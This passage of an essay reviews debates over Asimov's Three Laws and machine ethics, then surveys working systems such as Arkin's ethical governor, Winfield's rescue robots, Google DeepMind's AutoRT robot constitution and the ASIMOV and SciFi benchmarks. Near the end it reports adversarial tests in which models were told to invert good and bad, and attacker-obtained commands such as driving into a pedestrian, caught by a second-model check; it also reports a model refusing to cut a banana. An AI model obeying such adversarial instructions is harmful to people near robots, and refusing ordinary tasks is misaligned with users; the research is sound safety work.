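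The experiments also do not test half of the argument, the claim that fear leads to constraints. That claim is about engineers and lawmakers, but the participants were students, online volunteers and members of the public. Appel and colleagues distinguish between science fiction's effect on people who invent technology and its effect on people who decide whether to accept it. They tested only the second effect, and describe the evidence about fiction's influence on real inventions as mostly anecdotal.

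*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment designed to see whether AI experts respond differently to different arguments for AI safety. Researchers randomly assigned the experts to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither existential risk nor machines as capable as people.

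Researchers could use the same design to test robot designers instead of AI experts, replacing the warnings with a takeover story. This would still measure only what the designers said after reading. To learn whether the story affected the robots they build, researchers would have to give them something to build, then check whether those who had read the story were more likely to add a moral rule, a contact sensor or an off switch.

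## What roboticists give as their reasons

Lee McCauley, who e-mailed other researchers about the Three Laws, argued in 2007 that public fear would be the biggest obstacle to intelligent robots. He urged robotics laboratories, especially those developing autonomous humanoids, to take the fear into account. He considered it unfounded and complained that several people had made names for themselves partly by encouraging it. If public fear of machines leads designers to demand moral constraints, one would expect McCauley to have demanded them.

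But after reading his colleagues' replies, McCauley concluded that the Three Laws were impractical and that roboticists should instead hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath, in which doctors promise to help their patients and not to harm them. He also suggested ways of building safety constraints into robots, but he wanted the moral commitment to come from engineers, who can keep it without building robots that make moral judgements.

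### A handful of e-mails

McCauley sent "a handful of e-mails" to researchers he had met or whose papers he knew, and published five of the replies on his University of Memphis page. He described the responses as unscientific. They can't show how often roboticists think about public fear, because he blamed Hollywood for that fear in his e-mail before asking about the Laws.

Even with that prompt, only one of the five said anything about public fear. The other four discussed engineering.

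David Bourne, a principal scientist in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that nobody can be certain whether an instruction will drive a robot through a human being. Bourne thought a robot should look for people before it moves its arm quickly, but it may fail to see someone. Looking is also an action that might have consequences, so a robot that had to be certain would have to check its own checks forever. He also disliked the Third Law, which ranks a robot's self-protection below obedience. People make many mistakes when they program robots, so most robots have safety limits that stop them from moving faster or pushing harder than their design allows, even on command.

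Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, thought robots lacked the concepts the Laws depend on. He considered recognising a person as a person the easiest part, and most robots could not do that. They would also have to understand harm, intentions and the difference between themselves and others, then predict the result of a particular action.

Small errors in these tasks would add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot is right 95 per cent of the time about each of five things: whether a person is present, what the person intends, what would count as harm, what its own action would cause, and what would happen if it did nothing. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77 per cent of the time. Machines have become much better at recognising people since Blank wrote, in about 2006, but even perfect recognition would raise this figure only to 81 per cent.

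Blank also doubted that engineers could wire the rules into a robot's brain, as Asimov had imagined, and compared the task to preventing crime by brain surgery. He thought the behaviour of a robot clever enough to understand the Laws would probably come from many simpler systems working together, and nobody would know where to put a rule.

James Kuffner, also at Carnegie Mellon, similarly asked how anyone could encode "come to harm" in a computer, which deals only with logic and numbers.

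Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, wrote that everyone in the field knew the Laws but no textbook took them seriously enough to include them. The software that keeps a robot safe is complex and spread through the whole control system, so engineers can't easily reduce it to a ranked list. She added that the aims of the Laws were still a priority in any robot that interacts with people, and that their spirit was "very much alive and well". If she is right, designers routinely try to protect people, and public fear isn't needed to explain why.

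### Science fiction in research papers

Five replies to a leading question are a small sample, and published papers offer a much larger one. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for six spellings of "science fiction". They found 175 mentions in 83 papers, about 1.4 per cent of those searched. Fifty-one of the 83 used the term only once.

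They then set aside 31 papers in which the mention of science fiction had nothing to do with the research; in one, a volunteer remarked on the books she looked for online. That left 52 papers, fewer than 1 in 100. Twenty-one of them named a particular work or author, including *The Terminator* and Asimov, and the other 31 referred to science fiction only in general.

In the examples Jordan and colleagues quote, researchers mostly use fiction as a source of ideas or to say that the future has arrived. Some designers borrowed hand gestures from films, reasoning that film-makers have to invent gestures that audiences will understand at once. Others introduced companion robots by saying that such machines used to exist only in stories. The example closest to the takeover stories is a 2009 paper on conflict between people and software agents. It takes its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut,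 and it discusses Asimov's Second Law.

Jordan and colleagues sorted the 52 papers into five themes, and public fear is not one of them. This is only weak evidence that researchers ignore it. The themes describe what each paper is about, so a paper classed under robots could also mention frightened users. The search would also have missed papers that discuss *The Terminator* without using the words "science fiction". And most people who publish at CHI do not build robots.

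Counting mentions also misses any influence that researchers don't acknowledge. Clarke thought the Three Laws had become so familiar to roboticists and software developers that the laws affected the course of robotics, "if only subconsciously".

### Asimov's stories as design tests

In his two-part article of 1993 and 1994, Clarke openly used Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments in design, to test whether a set of rules could reliably control machines that act partly on their own. He found that the rules fail first over the meaning of their ordinary words.

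In one story, a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and wrecks the controls of a vital experiment. The word "human" is more dangerous, because a designer could define it by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot would then obey the First Law while harming everyone outside the definition. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Peter W. Singer (2009) describes a story in which robots commit genocide because they recognise only one group of people as human.

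Clarke also found that a robot can't apply the Laws without judgement. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. To save her life by hurting her slightly, he has to decide how much harm the First Law allows. Orders also require judgement, because the Second Law doesn't specify whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who doesn't know what the order will lead to.

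Public fear does appear in one of the stories. As Clarke retells it, a robot that looks human runs for public office and has to hide what it is, because if the voters found out, it would lose the election and other robots would face tighter constraints. An opponent tries to expose it but can't prove anything from its behaviour, since a robot that obeys the Three Laws acts just like a very good person. Voters would demand tighter constraints even though the robot already behaved well, so Asimov evidently didn't expect good behaviour alone to end the Frankenstein complex.

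Clarke himself took up the subject because of the effects computers were already having, not because of public fear. He wrote for people who worked with information technology, and he pointed out that many systems of the early 1990s were effectively robots, though they weren't called that. Computers ran chemical plants and warehouses, and office staff were finding it harder to question a machine's decisions. He wanted people to manage these effects at once. The problems he found with the Laws would remain even if the public liked robots.

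### Laws that favour human beings

Aaron Sloman, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, was the only correspondent who responded to McCauley's remark about public fear. He replied that intelligent machines were very unlikely to treat people worse than people already treat each other. He also expected more intelligent machines to be less prone to religious intolerance, greed or enjoyment of suffering, because they would have better things to do. He gave no further argument for this expectation, and many intelligent people have been cruel.

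Sloman had a better argument against the Laws themselves. He called them a form of "racialism or speciesism" (prejudice in favour of one's own species). He saw no reason why a robot that was as intelligent as a person, had lived as long, and had as many friends and dependants should live under different ethical laws from anyone else. He thought it would sometimes be wrong to implement the Laws in such a robot, even if engineers knew how.

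The objection applies only to robots that resemble people in the ways that matter morally, so making a robot vacuum cleaner obey is not unjust. Sloman accepted this limit and said that designers of all other robots have the same responsibilities as designers of nuclear power stations, dams and weapons.

Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, rejects the Laws without deciding whether robots are persons. She starts from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), about a robot named Andrew who behaves better than most of the people he meets and wants them to accept him as human. When two young men bully Andrew and plan to take him apart, he can't resist.

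If Andrew has moral standing, meaning that his interests count for their own sake, then it is wrong to impose Laws that leave him defenseless against any bully. For the case in which he has none, Anderson draws on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to each other. The same might be true of people who are cruel to robots that look and talk like human beings. The Laws don't permit anyone to abuse a robot, but she argues that people would naturally take them as permission if there were no other rules. She concludes that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not Andrew has moral standing.

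The second half of this argument is only as strong as the evidence for its psychological claim that cruelty to robots spreads to people. The first half raises a difficulty for any humanity-centred moral code. Sloman and Anderson object that the Laws put human beings first, but this is the feature that is supposed to reassure a frightened public. A manufacturer that took their advice and gave an advanced robot the right to defend itself would probably frighten people more.

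Anderson proposes starting with programs that advise people on ethical questions, in health care for example, and leave the decision to the person. This avoids the problem of moral standing for now, because people can use such a program without first settling whether it has any.

### Duties for people instead of robots

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. In summary:

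1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and this does not conflict with the first two laws.

Murphy and Woods thought the biggest fault of Asimov's First Law was that it made the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever built it, set it up badly or failed to stop it, and they would be right to do so no matter how well the robot could reason.

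Murphy and Woods wrote their own first law in response to habits they had seen among roboticists. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon drove an autonomous car from Pittsburgh towards Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions, and officials stopped them in Kansas. Radio signals will sometimes fail, yet designers didn't routinely make robots return home or stop when they lost contact. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, and developers to imagine what a panel of experts would write about them after an accident.

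Murphy and Woods's second law replaces obedience to everyone with responses that depend on who is speaking. A robot might ignore a hacker, but politely ask a stranger who exceeds his authority to have a superior confirm the order. The third law covers the transfer of control between person and machine, which research on aircraft had shown to be a common source of accidents. It also calls for some low-cost self-protection. Murphy and Woods were puzzled that an inexpensive Roomba vacuum cleaner could detect a staircase while many costly commercial robots could not fully protect themselves.

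They warned that a single failure could end an entire branch of robotics research, even if the operators had broken no law. Public opinion matters in their argument for this reason, not because of takeover stories. Like the acceptance argument, theirs holds that robots need public goodwill, but their remedy is careful engineering by people who expect to be held accountable for it.

Murphy and Woods also thought that fiction had made the public expect too much of robots. Entertainment had made the Three Laws so well known that journalists and even scientists discussed real robots in those terms, and Murphy and Woods urged roboticists to resist the pressure to do the same. The Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had similar worries when the film *I, Robot* came out, and set up a website to argue that the Laws were unsafe. Stories can therefore cause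 trouble by reassuring people as well as by frightening them, because people who believe that robots already have a built-in conscience may be less careful around them.

Some readers were attached to the old Laws. Murphy announced the article in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), on the website of CRASAR, a centre for rescue robotics, and reported that "the hate mail has started".

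Rodney Brooks met the same expectation at iRobot, which took its name from Asimov's book and makes both the Roomba and a military robot. Singer quotes him as saying that people ask whether the company's robots follow Asimov's laws, and that they don't because "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." Daniel Wilson, who would publish *Robopocalypse* two years later, gave Singer a similar reason, saying that the laws are in English and nobody knows how to program that.

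Singer's main explanation for why nobody applies the Laws is that customers don't want them. Armed forces fund much of robotics research, and they want robots that can kill, that ignore the enemy's orders and that nobody minds losing. They would reject a robot that obeyed the First Law. Singer argued that people should worry less about the morals of machines and more about a code of ethics for those who build, buy and use them.

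Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, has made the most thorough case for keeping responsibility with people. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) summarises her view that robots should remain in the service of human beings and that designers should deliberately avoid making them moral agents. In her best-known paper, "Robots Should Be Slaves", she argues that people must answer for what robots do because people will always own the robots they make and choose their goals. She did not mean by the title that anyone should abuse robots. In her view a robot is more like a novel than a child, because its author decides what goes into it.

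Bryson argues that society holds people responsible partly so that it can punish them, and that punishment works because people can't avoid feeling it. But engineers build AI systems out of separate parts, so they could remove whatever part made punishment unpleasant. When the European Parliament suggested in 2016 that some AI might be legally responsible for itself, Bryson and two law professors objected that such a machine would be the ultimate shell company, which a business could set up to take the blame.

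She also holds a version of the distortion claim. She began writing about AI and society in 1996, because some researchers were making the news by predicting that intelligent machines would take over the world. By 2008 she was more worried that people would escape blame by pretending that robots were responsible. She thinks that alarm about a future superintelligence makes people fear something decades away, when AI is already changing their lives. But that alarm came from scientists and philosophers, so it isn't clear how much of the distortion she could blame on films. She later helped write the British principles of robotics of 2010, which also assign responsibility to people.

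### The case for artificial moral agents

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who wanted to give machines ethical principles, made the most explicit appeal to frightening fiction. In 2007 they argued that society might not allow researchers to develop autonomous intelligent machines unless they could build in safeguards against unethical behaviour. As evidence that people fear such machines, they cited *R.U.R.*, HAL and *The Matrix*, all examples of machines with no ethical code mistreating people. They offered machine ethics as a more realistic answer than the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies altogether.

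This is the acceptance argument almost word for word, including the films. But they also argued that autonomous machines could hurt people and that trying to program ethics might improve ethical theory. Either reason would justify the research even if films had never made people afraid of machines, so their article can't show that public fear motivated them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collected the reasons that the Andersons and others had given for building artificial moral agents, and found none of them good enough:

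| Reason for building moral machines | Objection |
|---|---|
| People will inevitably need them | Machines can work in life-and-death settings without making moral decisions |
| They would not harm people | Engineers already make dangerous machines safe with guards, sensors and limits on use |
| Complex robots are unpredictable | People can restrict where they use an unpredictable machine |
| The public would trust them more | It is unclear whom or what the public would be trusting |
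| They would refuse immoral orders | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, and a refusal limits people's freedom |
| They would reason better than people | Nobody has an agreed standard to judge them by, and people might lose their own moral skills |
| Building them would teach us about morality | Ethical theories are a poor guide to how people actually reason |

Their example for the first row is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decision. For the second row, they point to the guards on lawnmowers and the sensors in lift doors. They suspect that the word "moral" mainly helps to sell robots, by encouraging buyers to believe that the machine cares about them. They would rather describe a safe robot as "safe". They also proposed a moratorium on selling robots that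 claim to reason ethically.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers each answer the critique. One of them, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, gives a good example of a robot that is safe but not moral. A patient with a serious illness and a clear mind decides to stop eating, and her robot carer goes on feeding her without hurting her. No safety limit would prevent this, but the robot might not need a conscience either. A button that stops the feeding would be enough, provided that someone had already decided she was entitled to press it.

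Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, grants that a cash machine needs no moral reasoning, because its designers can foresee everything it will do. But he thinks a robot that could learn about any subject and go anywhere would know a great deal about how people come to harm, and that it would be unwise to build one without also teaching it that harm is bad. Restricting where people use the robot, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest, would defeat the purpose of building it to go anywhere. This is the best reply to their third objection, although it applies to very few of the robots on sale when he wrote it.

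The Andersons say they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it, and Bryson wants the same. Unlike her, they think a machine can make a correct ethical decision, and justify it, without being accountable for it.

In *Making moral machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) defend building such machines by distinguishing those that are safe by design from those that apply moral principles. A kettle that switches itself off when it draws too much current is safe by design, and nobody objects to it. A driverless car that can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller number is applying a moral principle. Formosa and Ryan think engineers could already build a crude version of such a car, but they treat whether engineers should as a separate question. They also address the objection that people want robots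 to remain slaves, and that it would be wrong to keep moral agents as slaves. They reply that a machine with such narrow moral abilities has no important moral status, so people could go on using it as a slave without wronging it. Nor do they see disagreement among philosophers as an obstacle, because killing people for fun is wrong on every plausible moral theory. The dispute continued in March 2026, when *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) cited both their defence and Susan Anderson's criticism of the Three Laws.

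### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate the case for robots that refuse immoral orders with *Robot and Frank*, the film that German students watched in the experiment on care robots. In the film, Frank persuades his robot to help him return to burglary. This argument for moral constraints draws partly on fiction but not on fear of revolt, because Frank's robot is too obliging.

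Burglary is an easy case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and they doubt that anyone can say what a good robot would do. The Andersons have described one way for a machine to work out such an answer, based on the utilitarian theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. For each person whom an action affects, the machine estimates how intense the pleasure or displeasure will be (from 2 to −2), how long it will last and how probable it is. It then adds up the results:

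total net pleasure = sum of (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose the wine has a 0.9 probability of giving a man mild pleasure (1) for a tenth of a day and a 0.4 probability of giving him a headache (−1) for half a day. Fetching it scores 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.11. Refusing has a 0.9 probability of annoying him (−1) for a twentieth of a day, which scores −0.045. Refusing scores higher, so the robot refuses. If the probability of a headache were 0.2, fetching the wine would score 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, and the robot would fetch it.

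A formula like this partly answers Kuffner's question about how to put harm into numbers. The arithmetic is simple, but the decision depends on a guess about a headache. All the figures here are invented. The formula also gives no weight to the man's right to choose for himself. The Andersons acknowledge that utilitarian calculations can override people's rights, and they prefer a set of several duties in which a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Somebody then has to decide how strong each duty is, which is Speedy's problem again.

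An owner might also send back a robot that refused him wine, so a moral code could make a robot less acceptable.

### Would moral reasoning win trust?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins trace the public's fear of AI to warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking rather than to films. They quote the researcher Wiegel, who expected artificial moral agents to increase people's confidence in machines that act on their behalf, and they raise several objections.

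They first distinguish what people accept from what is acceptable. People accept phones that track their movements, but this does not make the tracking right. Similarly, a moral code might persuade people to take a robot into their homes without making that a good idea. The point is sound, so showing that a moral code would help sell robots does not show that people should accept them.

Next they ask what the public would be trusting. If it is the robot's program, the program has to be open to inspection. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is how a company develops its robots, the company needs standards and certificates, like the Fairtrade label on coffee. In each case people gain confidence from information about the robot or its makers, and a robot with no moral reasoning could come with the same information. This is a serious problem for the acceptance argument,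 because there is an easier way to win the public's confidence than building moral reasoning into robots.

Their last objection is weaker. They find it inconsistent to say both that robots need morals because they are unpredictable and that people will trust robots. But a patient can trust a surgeon without being able to predict the cuts. Erica Neely, one of the eight who replied, similarly argues that people trust others because of how they usually behave, even when they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent.

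The other replies on trust in Poulsen and colleagues do not mention films, and they hardly defend the idea that moral reasoning is what reassures people. The Andersons rely on transparency and consistency. Their machine can justify its behaviour by citing the ethical principle it acts on, and anyone can examine the agreed cases from which it learned that principle. Adam Poulsen wants a robot's ethics to be demonstrable, but he would also make the robot sociable. Ben Byford thinks that people lose trust in a system mainly when they feel misled by those behind it.

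Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built experimental ethical robots, doubts the argument that moral robots will increase trust, and points out that nobody will know until someone tests it in field trials. He thinks an elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. If it then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it over time. He doubts that her trust would depend much on whether the robot behaved ethically.

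A field trial could separate these possibilities by lending each person one of four versions of the same care robot, with or without moral rules and with or without explanations. If explanations raised trust equally in robots with and without moral rules, and the rules alone did not raise it, Winfield would be right. Suitable volunteers would be hard to find, because the acceptance argument is about people too frightened to have a robot in the house, and they are the least likely to sign up for a month with one.

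## Moral rules and safety limits in working robots

The computer scientists Weld and Etzioni gave the acceptance argument as the reason for their design work. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), they warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. They then worked out how a planning program, which searches for a series of actions that will achieve a goal, could obey part of Asimov's First Law. Their main example was a "softbot", a software robot that works on computer files and has no physical body.

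### Rules in logic

Weld and Etzioni let the user give the program "don't disturb" conditions. A plan respects such a condition if every instance of it that was true at the start is still true after each step. The program does not have to fix violations that already exist. If anyone can already read a private file, the program may leave it that way, but it may not make another one readable.

Suppose a user wants to protect files that have no backup. The condition is that, for every file, either a copy exists on tape or the file itself still exists. The user then orders the softbot to free some disk space, and the program considers deleting a paper that nobody has backed up. It compares the deletion with the condition, finds a conflict, and has four ways of dealing with it:

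1. It can ignore the conflict if the harmful result was already true at the start. The paper still exists, so this doesn't apply.
2. If the action has the harmful result only in certain circumstances, it can plan to avoid those circumstances. Deleting a file always removes it, so this doesn't apply either.
3. It can satisfy the condition in another way, in this case by copying the paper to tape first.
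4. It can leave the action out and look for another way to free the space.

If there is no safe plan, the program refuses the order. Weld and Etzioni also added weaker "restore" conditions, which make the program clean up after itself, for example by recompressing files it had to expand. An order overrides a restore condition but not a don't-disturb condition. Weld and Etzioni took the ranking of safety above obedience from Asimov and the mechanism from existing planning software, which already checked whether one step would undo another.

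The paper has worked examples but no trials. The method assumes that the program has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable results. Those assumptions are nearly true of a computer with little other activity, but far from true of a busy road. The user also has to list the conditions that count as harm. Weld and Etzioni did little with the second half of the First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. They expected users to find a program that protected them from themselves "extremely annoying", and they feared it might neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers.

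Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied logical constraints to machines meant to hurt people. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that sits between an armed robot's planning software and its weapons. When the planner proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and confirms that the force is proportionate. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. If the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the planner, which can try something else, and warns the human operator about the constraint at risk of being violated.

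Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulation. One test case was based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone filmed Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral and the operators held their fire because their rules protected cemeteries. A governor can apply that rule if somebody has already entered the cemeteries' locations. The demonstration is not evidence that a robot could distinguish a fighter from a mourner. In an earlier report, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin listed translating the laws of war into a form machines can use among the "daunting problems" remaining. He did not know whether the US Defense Department would ever use his design. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a project "and get little or no feedback".

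Arkin said he aimed to reduce civilian deaths by building robots that obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and he hoped that nobody would ever need them. He also wanted robots to fit "international and societal expectations", which is the closest he comes to the acceptance argument. A reader who commented on Schneier on Security noted that Arkin's report doesn't mention films like *The Terminator*, and quoted its description of the Three Laws as "at best a strawman". Other readers brought up such films, and one complained that scientists had forgotten what happens in the Terminator and Matrix series when AI controls weapons. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had developed another version of the governor for health care.

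Alan Winfield's robots come closer to the First Law as Asimov wrote it, because they are programmed to rescue. In 2014 Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu used small wheeled robots in an arena where a marked patch of floor represented a hole. They called one robot the A-robot, after Asimov. Another represented a human and drove towards the hole without detecting it. About twice a second, the A-robot simulated the results of each move it could make, for itself and for the other robot. If the simulation showed the other robot falling in, the A-robot chose a move that would prevent the fall, even at some risk to itself. In practice it drove into the other robot's path, and the other robot turned aside to avoid a collision.

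This worked when one robot was in danger. When the team sent two robots towards the hole at once, the A-robot sometimes saved one and occasionally saved both, but in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. It made a fresh decision every half second, so a small movement by either robot could make it switch from one rescue to the other, and it lost time going back and forth. Speedy had stalled between two rules, whereas the A-robot was switching between two robots covered by the same rule. Making it finish whichever rescue it began would stop the switching but would not settle which robot it should save.

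Winfield's team had also made harm very easy for the A-robot to recognise by defining it as entering a patch of floor whose position the robot knew. They argued that robots will need to be more than safe if people are to trust them. That resembles the acceptance argument, although Winfield later doubted that moral behaviour would do much to win trust. He and Dieter Vanderelst also showed that a small change to such a robot's code can make it competitive or aggressive instead of helpful. A robot that can predict what will hurt people has most of what it needs to hurt them on purpose, so a manufacturer that installs this kind of moral code also has to protect it from tampering.

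### Rules in English

Large language models have removed Daniel Wilson's objection that nobody knew how to program laws written in English. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to choose or judge a robot's actions, much like the lists some developers write for chatbots.

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) wrote a constitution for a fleet of office robots at Google DeepMind. Each robot had a camera and one arm on a wheeled base. The researchers wanted to record the robots practising a wide variety of tasks in real buildings and use the recordings to train other robots. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts in four buildings. Each supervisor usually watched three to five robots at a time.

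A robot would stop in front of a kitchen counter, for example, and take a picture. One model described the scene in words, and a language model suggested tasks. A check then sorted the tasks into those the robot could do alone, those that needed a human operator at the controls, and those to reject. The constitution was part of the instructions for both suggesting and sorting the tasks.

The robots' rules begin with Asimov's laws, with two changes. The researchers removed the clause about harm through inaction, partly because the robots could do so little. This leaves the same shortened law that worries Susan Calvin in "Little Lost Robot". They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people were likely to ask for things that would damage the robots. Under further rules, the robots must not attempt tasks involving people, animals or other living things, handle anything sharp or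 electrical, lift anything heavier than a book, or take on a job that needs two arms.

To test the constitution, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, such as people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without any constitution or check, 9 of the 50 suggested tasks were safe. Adding the constitution to the instructions for suggesting tasks raised that to 35 of 50. A check that also used the constitution then removed 10 of the 15 unsafe tasks, along with 10 of the 35 safe ones. The check did less well in ordinary use, where the model rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks in a sample of 259 suggestions. Human operators rejected the other 14.

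The constitution evidently helped, but the researchers added or removed all the rules together, so the test can't show that Asimov's part contributed. Their printed examples suggest that the more mundane rules accounted for most of the effect. The model refused to move a fire extinguisher because it was too heavy and to cut paper with scissors because they were sharp. In the sample answers the researchers wrote to guide the model, the law against injury appears once, as the reason for refusing to pick up a person, which the ban on tasks involving humans would have ruled out anyway.

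The robots also had safety limits that applied whatever the language model decided. They stopped moving if the force on their joints passed a threshold. A supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless the area was barricaded, and anyone could stop a robot by pressing a physical button. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand. Ahn and colleagues explain that a model may not follow its instructions and that some unsafe tasks will get past the check. Google DeepMind's public account, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), credits Asimov with inspiring some of the rules and warns that instructions to a model cannot guarantee safety on their own. Neither source gives public fear as a reason for the constitution.

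### Which constitution works best?

A few people wrote AutoRT's rules by thinking about what might go wrong. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, had models write the rules instead and built the ASIMOV benchmark to test them. They did this because developers were giving control of robots to models that sometimes make things up and that people can trick into misbehaving.

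The benchmark tests judgments of whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, such as crushing rubbish with a robot's gripper while a curious child watches. Some of the situations come from pictures of real homes and offices to which an image generator added a hazard, such as a chainsaw. Others come from American hospitals' injury reports, and the rest are dilemmas, some from science fiction. People labelled only 1,140 of the benchmark's nearly 3 million instructions.

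The researchers also had a model look for situations in which a rule fails and amend the rule to handle them. For example, the First Law might stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save her life, so the model adds an exception that allows the robot to minimise harm. Some amended rules grew very long.

In the scores below, "normal" is the percentage of a model's judgements that agreed with people's. "Adversary" is the same percentage after the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution.

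| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Do as a good person would, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

A constitution about as long as a short novel had the best average score, 84.3 per cent, though a short rule about acting like a good person scored slightly higher under normal conditions. The Three Laws scored only 1.5 points higher than no constitution, and even that gap overstates their benefit, because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question. The Laws did worse after being amended ten times.

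A long constitution is therefore mainly useful for protecting against a model that someone has corrupted. But the adversary in this test told the model to keep obeying the constitution, and a person who had really taken over a robot would probably leave that instruction out.

Sermanet and colleagues also used constitutions to check seven dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian, that an attacker had obtained from a model controlling a self-driving vehicle. A second model given Asimov's laws (including the Zeroth) caught five. With the same careful prompting but no laws, it caught all seven. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the laws did harm, but the result suggests that the check by a second model mattered more than Asimov's laws.

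In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution let a person cut a banana with a knife but objected when a hand was on the board instead. Another time, it objected to cutting the banana, which it classed as a fragile item, and it protected an egg as a living thing. The researchers regard protecting the egg as a moral judgement on which people disagree, but few people would object to cutting a banana. In September 2025 Google DeepMind released a second version of the benchmark, which adds video and tests whether a model notices danger in time to intervene.

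### From plots to constitutions

*SciFi-Benchmark*, by some of the same researchers, supplied the science fiction in the ASIMOV collection. It opens with *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator* and *2001*, and with the worry that such stories have caused. No other project described here depends so heavily on fiction, although it uses the stories as a supply of difficult cases, whether or not they frighten anyone. The method has seven steps:

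1. A language model lists works in which a robot or AI makes a good or bad decision. The list has 824 entries, including 95 scientific books.
2. For each work, the model lists the moments at which a machine decides something.
3. For each moment, it describes the situation and what the machine did, then invents other things the machine could have done, some good and some bad. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.
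4. It writes rules that would forbid the bad answers and allow the good ones, 13,426 in all.
5. A program assembles some of the rules into a constitution, either at random or one at a time. In the second method, a model discards any rule with an ethical problem, and if two rules overlap it keeps the more important one. Filling a constitution of 128 rules this way meant rejecting 1,446 for overlap and 579 for ethical problems.
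6. The model looks for faults in each rule and rewrites it, up to ten times.
7. Three people label the answers to a test set of 51 questions as desirable or undesirable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judges whether each answer violates the constitution, and the score is the percentage of its judgements that agree with the people's.

A rule from *R.U.R.* shows why the researchers added the sixth step. It initially forbade a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception that the play's rebel robots could have used to justify their revolt. By its fifth amendment, the rule forbade self-defence that put any human at risk. The model's rule then matched Asimov's ranking of the First Law above the Third.

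The model relied on its memory of these books and films, without consulting the originals, and it made mistakes. For example, it described Skynet as attacking to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks because it considers humans a threat to itself. The researchers reply that an invented dilemma tests a model as well as an accurate one. That is reasonable for a test of models, but the mistakes make the collection less reliable as evidence about fiction.

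In the main results, which are weaker than they look, machines in the stories made the decision people wanted only 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini's judgements agreed with people's 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8 per cent with one.

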